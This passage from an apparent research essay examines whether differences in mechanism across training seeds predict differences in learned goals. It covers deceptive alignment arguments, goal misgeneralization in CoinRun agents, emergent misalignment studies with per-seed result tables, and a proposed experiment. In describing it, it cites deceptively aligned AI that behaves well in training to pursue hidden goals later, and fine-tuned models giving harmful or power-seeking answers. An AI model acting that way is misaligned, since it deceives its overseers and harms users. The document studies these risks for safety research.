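He argues that training favors deceptive alignment whichever view is right. A deceptively aligned system has a long-term goal other than the one its trainers want, and behaves as they want because this helps it pursue that goal later. One of his arguments is that few goals match what the trainers want, but almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to behave well in training. Carlsmith makes a more tentative argument of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, which they don't.

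Modular addition illustrates the problem with simple counting. In the main setup of Nanda and colleagues, there were 113 to the power of about 8,900 ways to fill in the held-out cells. Only one of them is addition, and all five runs found it. A counting argument therefore also needs an account of which solutions training is likely to find, which Hubinger tries to give by comparing how simple different goals are. None of this reasoning uses measurements of how much seeds differ.

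Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger come closer to the strong inference in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). They ask how much networks from different seeds differ in their internal representations and in how they generalize, and whether more capable systems would also differ in their goals and deceptiveness. They list other aspects of path dependence, such as whether the circuits that form early in training survive to the end. They accept that these aspects could vary separately, but group them because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated". They also suggest there may be a general factor of path dependence, a single quantity that makes a training process high or low on all of these aspects.

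If such a factor existed, a training process that produced varied mechanisms would probably produce varied goals too. But Hebbar and Hubinger offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and they are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. One commenter replied that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not, so there may be no general answer.

No one appears to have defended the strong inference outright. *Ambiguous out-of-distribution generalization on an algorithmic task* (2025) makes an argument closer to the weak one. It argues that safety training may do less to determine what a model learns, because it uses much less data than the training before it. A model could then look well aligned to its developers and still have learned something that causes harm once people use it.

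### Why the three known differences are poor stand-ins

Frequencies are the clearest counterexample to the inference that different mechanisms imply different goals. Networks that have learned to add modulo 113 rarely use exactly the same set of frequencies, but they all give the same answers. Goals are defined here by behavior, so a difference that never changes an answer can't be a difference in goals.

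Frequencies vary freely across seeds because they are interchangeable under relabelling, which goals rarely are. Hubinger gives the example of a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Both color and shape fit the training data, but he reports that the network always uses color, regardless of the seed.

One could design a task with interchangeable goals. Suppose that a red gem and a blue gem always lie together in a maze, and that the network's design and initial weights treat the two colors alike. If a trained agent prefers one color when the gems are apart, it is equally likely to prefer red or blue. But an intended goal and a harmful one would hardly ever be symmetric in this way.

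Clock and Pizza produce the same answers and may be a single algorithm. In the original sweeps, which of the two a network learned depended mostly on its architecture. If goals depended on architecture as strongly, developers could control them through the design, and comparing seeds would reveal little.

A network that fails to generalize gives different answers, but a developer can find and discard it by testing on held-out examples. That test may not distinguish two goals, because both can fit all the training data and all the held-out data of the same kind. Better comparisons for a difference in goals are networks that differ only in whether they succeed on longer inputs, and language models that learn different grammar rules.

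### Two reasons to study mechanisms anyway

Networks that behave the same now may behave differently after more training. *Ambiguous out-of-distribution generalization on an algorithmic task* provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained networks until they had learned the complete table for permutations of five objects, then continued training on only the 55% of cells where this table agrees with another group's. About 7% of the networks lost part of the original table, although they still got every shared cell right. A few of these later recovered it.

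All the networks had learned the same table before the second phase, and every training step used all the examples, so random example order can't explain why only some networks changed. The cause must be the weights or something else left over from the first phase. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks that changed had a different mechanism, such as different representations, or only weights of a different size.

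Small tasks are also useful for testing tools that compare mechanisms, because researchers can work out the right answer independently. The dispute over Clock and Pizza, for example, cast doubt on the two scores that had seemed to separate the procedures. If researchers can't rely on a tool to determine whether two networks add in the same way, they have little reason to trust it to compare two language models. Small networks are therefore useful for developing methods even if the strong inference is false.

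### One hundred runs from the same language model

Repeated training runs that are tested on unfamiliar inputs give better evidence about generalization. The best-known example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which trained BERT, a language model that is very small by current standards, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

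On ordinary test examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs for shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object trade places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Across runs, accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

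Results were reasonably consistent across runs in five of the diagnostic test's six main categories. In the sixth, which includes the examples with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Even the best run was not much better than guessing there, and no run had clearly learned the right rule. The seed mainly affected how strongly a run relied on the shortcut.

Some variation between runs comes from the test set, because a run can happen to do well on the particular examples it contains. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates the size of this effect, including for 1,000 runs of each of two versions of BERT on a task of recognizing paraphrases. For the smaller version, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of test examples was only 0.21. For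 the larger version, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The choice of test examples therefore accounted for about 93% of the variance in the smaller version and about 14% in the larger one. This effect can't explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it could easily explain small differences between seeds in other studies.

In these BERT runs, an internal difference did go together with a difference in behavior. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that did relatively well on the diagnostic test lay in a separate basin from the ones that failed. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, separated from other basins by weights with higher loss. This is some evidence that internal differences can reveal how a network generalizes. But a network's basin doesn't explain how it processes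 a sentence, and the result doesn't show that more variation inside networks means more variation in behavior.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent that moves towards something in a game is closer to having a goal than a classifier that follows a rule for labelling sentences. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. During ordinary training, the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places after training. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

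In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also found that a modest change, letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, was enough for the agent to learn to reach coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that goal misgeneralization became less likely as more of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

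An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate alone doesn't show that it seeks coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from an interest in coins. The standard agent also moved past coins without going back for them.

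These experiments mainly show how the training levels affect the goal, and they don't measure how often changing the seed alone changes it. They suggest that an ambiguous task needn't produce varied goals. Agents trained on the usual levels reliably favored the right end of the level over the coin, even though both fit the rewards equally well. If every seed led to the same wrong goal, comparing seeds would not reveal the problem.

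In reinforcement learning, the seed can also affect later training data, because an agent's actions determine which situations it trains on next and a small early difference can change them. Networks that fill in a fixed table don't have this feedback, so how they vary across seeds may be a poor guide to how agents vary.

### Misaligned answers from repeated runs

The closest studies of recent language models are about emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions. The training examples contain only code, so they don't directly determine how the model should answer those questions.

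Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 openly available models with two seeds each. For each seed, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code, with the same number of examples and the same method, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the original ones. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the difference between the two copies, with higher numbers meaning that insecure code did more harm:

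| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. (Schreiber and Goldstein write that six models never showed the effect, but their table has seven.) Researchers using a single seed could have classified the three models with mixed results as either susceptible or safe.

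Still, a significant result for one seed and not for the other doesn't prove that the two seeds differ. The first results for Llama and Qwen3-235B are almost the same size, 0.99 and 1.02, but only the Qwen3-235B result is significant. Two seeds are also far too few to estimate a range. The choice of model mattered more than the seed, since seven models showed no effect and one showed an effect of more than 3 points with both seeds.

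The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the direction were random in each model, all five would agree about one time in sixteen. The agreement may be chance, or the same seed number may have given every model the same order of examples, and that order may influence the size of the effect.

The seed also affected how soon misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last point in the 40 training steps at which the copy trained on insecure code was not yet significantly worse. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. So for some models, whether two seeds appear to differ depends on when training stops, as it does for networks that grok at different times.

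Other studies repeat their runs but focus on the effect of the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on good and bad advice in several fields, with three seeds for each version. Bad advice led to broad misalignment and good advice didn't, so the data had a clear effect beyond any difference between seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also uses three seeds but reports only the average, which hides how much the runs differed.

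There is also evidence against much path dependence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same risky financial advice in every run, and tried to steer it towards a better outcome by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other, which could mean that training had found a different kind of solution. The largest such differences were small and shrank as the number of test questions grew, so they were probably mostly measurement noise. However, this experiment used a single model and dataset, and varied the learning rate rather than the seed.

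Models with the same overall misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets on eight kinds of misaligned behavior. Some of the trained models had nearly identical overall rates but differed substantially in which behaviors were affected. The same might be true of two seeds, so a comparison of seeds should report the rate for each kind of behavior as well as the overall rate.

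All these runs start from the same pretrained model, so they don't show any differences that might arise during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Complete training runs could therefore vary more than these studies suggest, including in their goals.

### Experiments that come close to testing the link

Testing the strong inference requires many seeds, a task with two solutions that perform equally well in training, and measurements of both the mechanism each model uses and which solution it learns. Two studies meet most of these requirements.

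*Ambiguous out-of-distribution generalization on an algorithmic task* uses pairs of groups whose tables agree in more than half of their cells. The researchers trained networks only on the shared cells, so two different complete tables fit the training data perfectly. They then checked which table each network followed in the remaining cells. The seed changed only the initial weights. In the table below, a "switch" has two settings, and combining it with a group doubles the number of elements:

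| First table | Second table | Cells that agree | Learned the first | Learned the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | Even permutations of five objects, with a switch | 55% | about 4% | about 6% |
| Permutations of four objects | Even permutations of four objects, with a switch | 58% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Addition modulo 48, with a switch | A variant in which order matters | 75% | only this one | none |

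The first row comes from 100 networks and the second from 10,000. Most of these networks learned neither table. Among those that learned one, two randomly chosen networks would have learned different tables about 48% of the time in the first row, 13% in the second and never in the third. The first figure is very rough because it comes from only ten networks. The seed changed the initial weights in all three cases, so how much the outcome varied depended heavily on which two solutions were available.

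This is further evidence against estimating the variation in goals without considering the goals themselves. It isn't a full test, because the researchers didn't classify each network's mechanism. They found that training loss, weight size and a measure of complexity were somewhat related to which table a network had learned.

They also tested when a network's choice became stable by slightly changing its weights at various points in training and then resuming training. The choice became stable well before it was visible in the network's answers, so an internal measurement might predict the outcome earlier than a behavioral test.

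*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured both mechanism and behavior in 270 small transformers trained to classify sequences of brackets. Every valid training example had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every invalid training example failed both conditions, so a network could learn to check either. The test used sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't properly nested.

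The experiment covered 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay. Each had 15 runs, from five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training examples. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary sequences, but on the test sequences most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while deeper networks could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the nesting rule on the same kind of task.

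The team then looked for attention heads that, on ordinary sequences, track whether more brackets have closed than opened so far. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test sequences. This held among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks, so depth alone didn't explain it. In this case, the mechanism helped predict which rule a network would follow, which ordinary test results couldn't show.

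When the team made all the attention heads spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of tracking head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but networks with the other, more common type followed it more often. Having the more common type was therefore associated with following the rule, even though those heads interfered with it. The change lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so tests on familiar inputs were a poor guide to what the attention did on unfamiliar ones.

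A third, smaller cluster contained one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which judged the test sequences by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary sequences, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect in ordinary use can determine what a network does on other inputs. That would be a better reason to study mechanisms than variation in frequencies is.

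These results link a particular mechanism to a particular rule, but the strong inference requires that settings with more varied mechanisms also have more varied outcomes. The team chose to look at bracket-tracking heads because those heads had an obvious connection to nesting. Choosing the right feature would be harder in a system whose possible goals are unknown.

### A fuller test

A direct test could use small agents in a game like CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The experiment would go as follows:

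1. Choose about 20 settings that differ in width, depth or weight decay, and use the same training levels in all of them. If the levels also differed, more varied levels might reduce both kinds of variation and make them look related.
2. Train 400 agents in each setting, with separate seeds for the initial weights and for the randomness during training. With 100 agents, the share that learns a given goal would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. With 400, this falls to about 5.
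3. Discard agents that can't complete ordinary levels, and record how many there were, so that failures of skill don't count as differences in goals.
4. Classify each agent's mechanism using ordinary levels only, by a method fixed in advance. One version of the classification should treat relabelled solutions as the same and another should treat them as different.
5. Put the coin and the end of the level in different places, and record which one each agent goes to. Testing each agent on two separate sets of levels would show how much of the variation is noise.

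For each setting, one would then calculate the chance that two agents differ in mechanism and the chance that they differ in goal. If the strong inference is right, goals should differ more often in settings where mechanisms differ more often. The inference would fail, at least for this task, if mechanisms varied widely in every setting while nearly all agents ran to the end of the level.

Researchers could also use the same agents to test whether an individual agent's mechanism predicts its goal. They would fit a prediction rule on half of the agents and check whether it does better on the other half than always guessing the most common goal in that setting. An internal measure could pass this test even if the strong inference failed, as the bracket-tracking heads suggest.

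Finally, one could train all the agents a little further on the same new levels, with the coin still at the end of each level. Some agents that made the same choices before might then make different ones. If their earlier mechanisms predicted which agents would change, differences in mechanism between networks that behave alike would matter for their later goals.

The experiment would need 8,000 runs. That many is feasible for very small networks, since 10,000 were trained on the tables for four objects, but agents take longer to train. The result would still apply only to small agents with two simple goals. Larger systems may have many possible goals, and their developers may not know which ones to test for.
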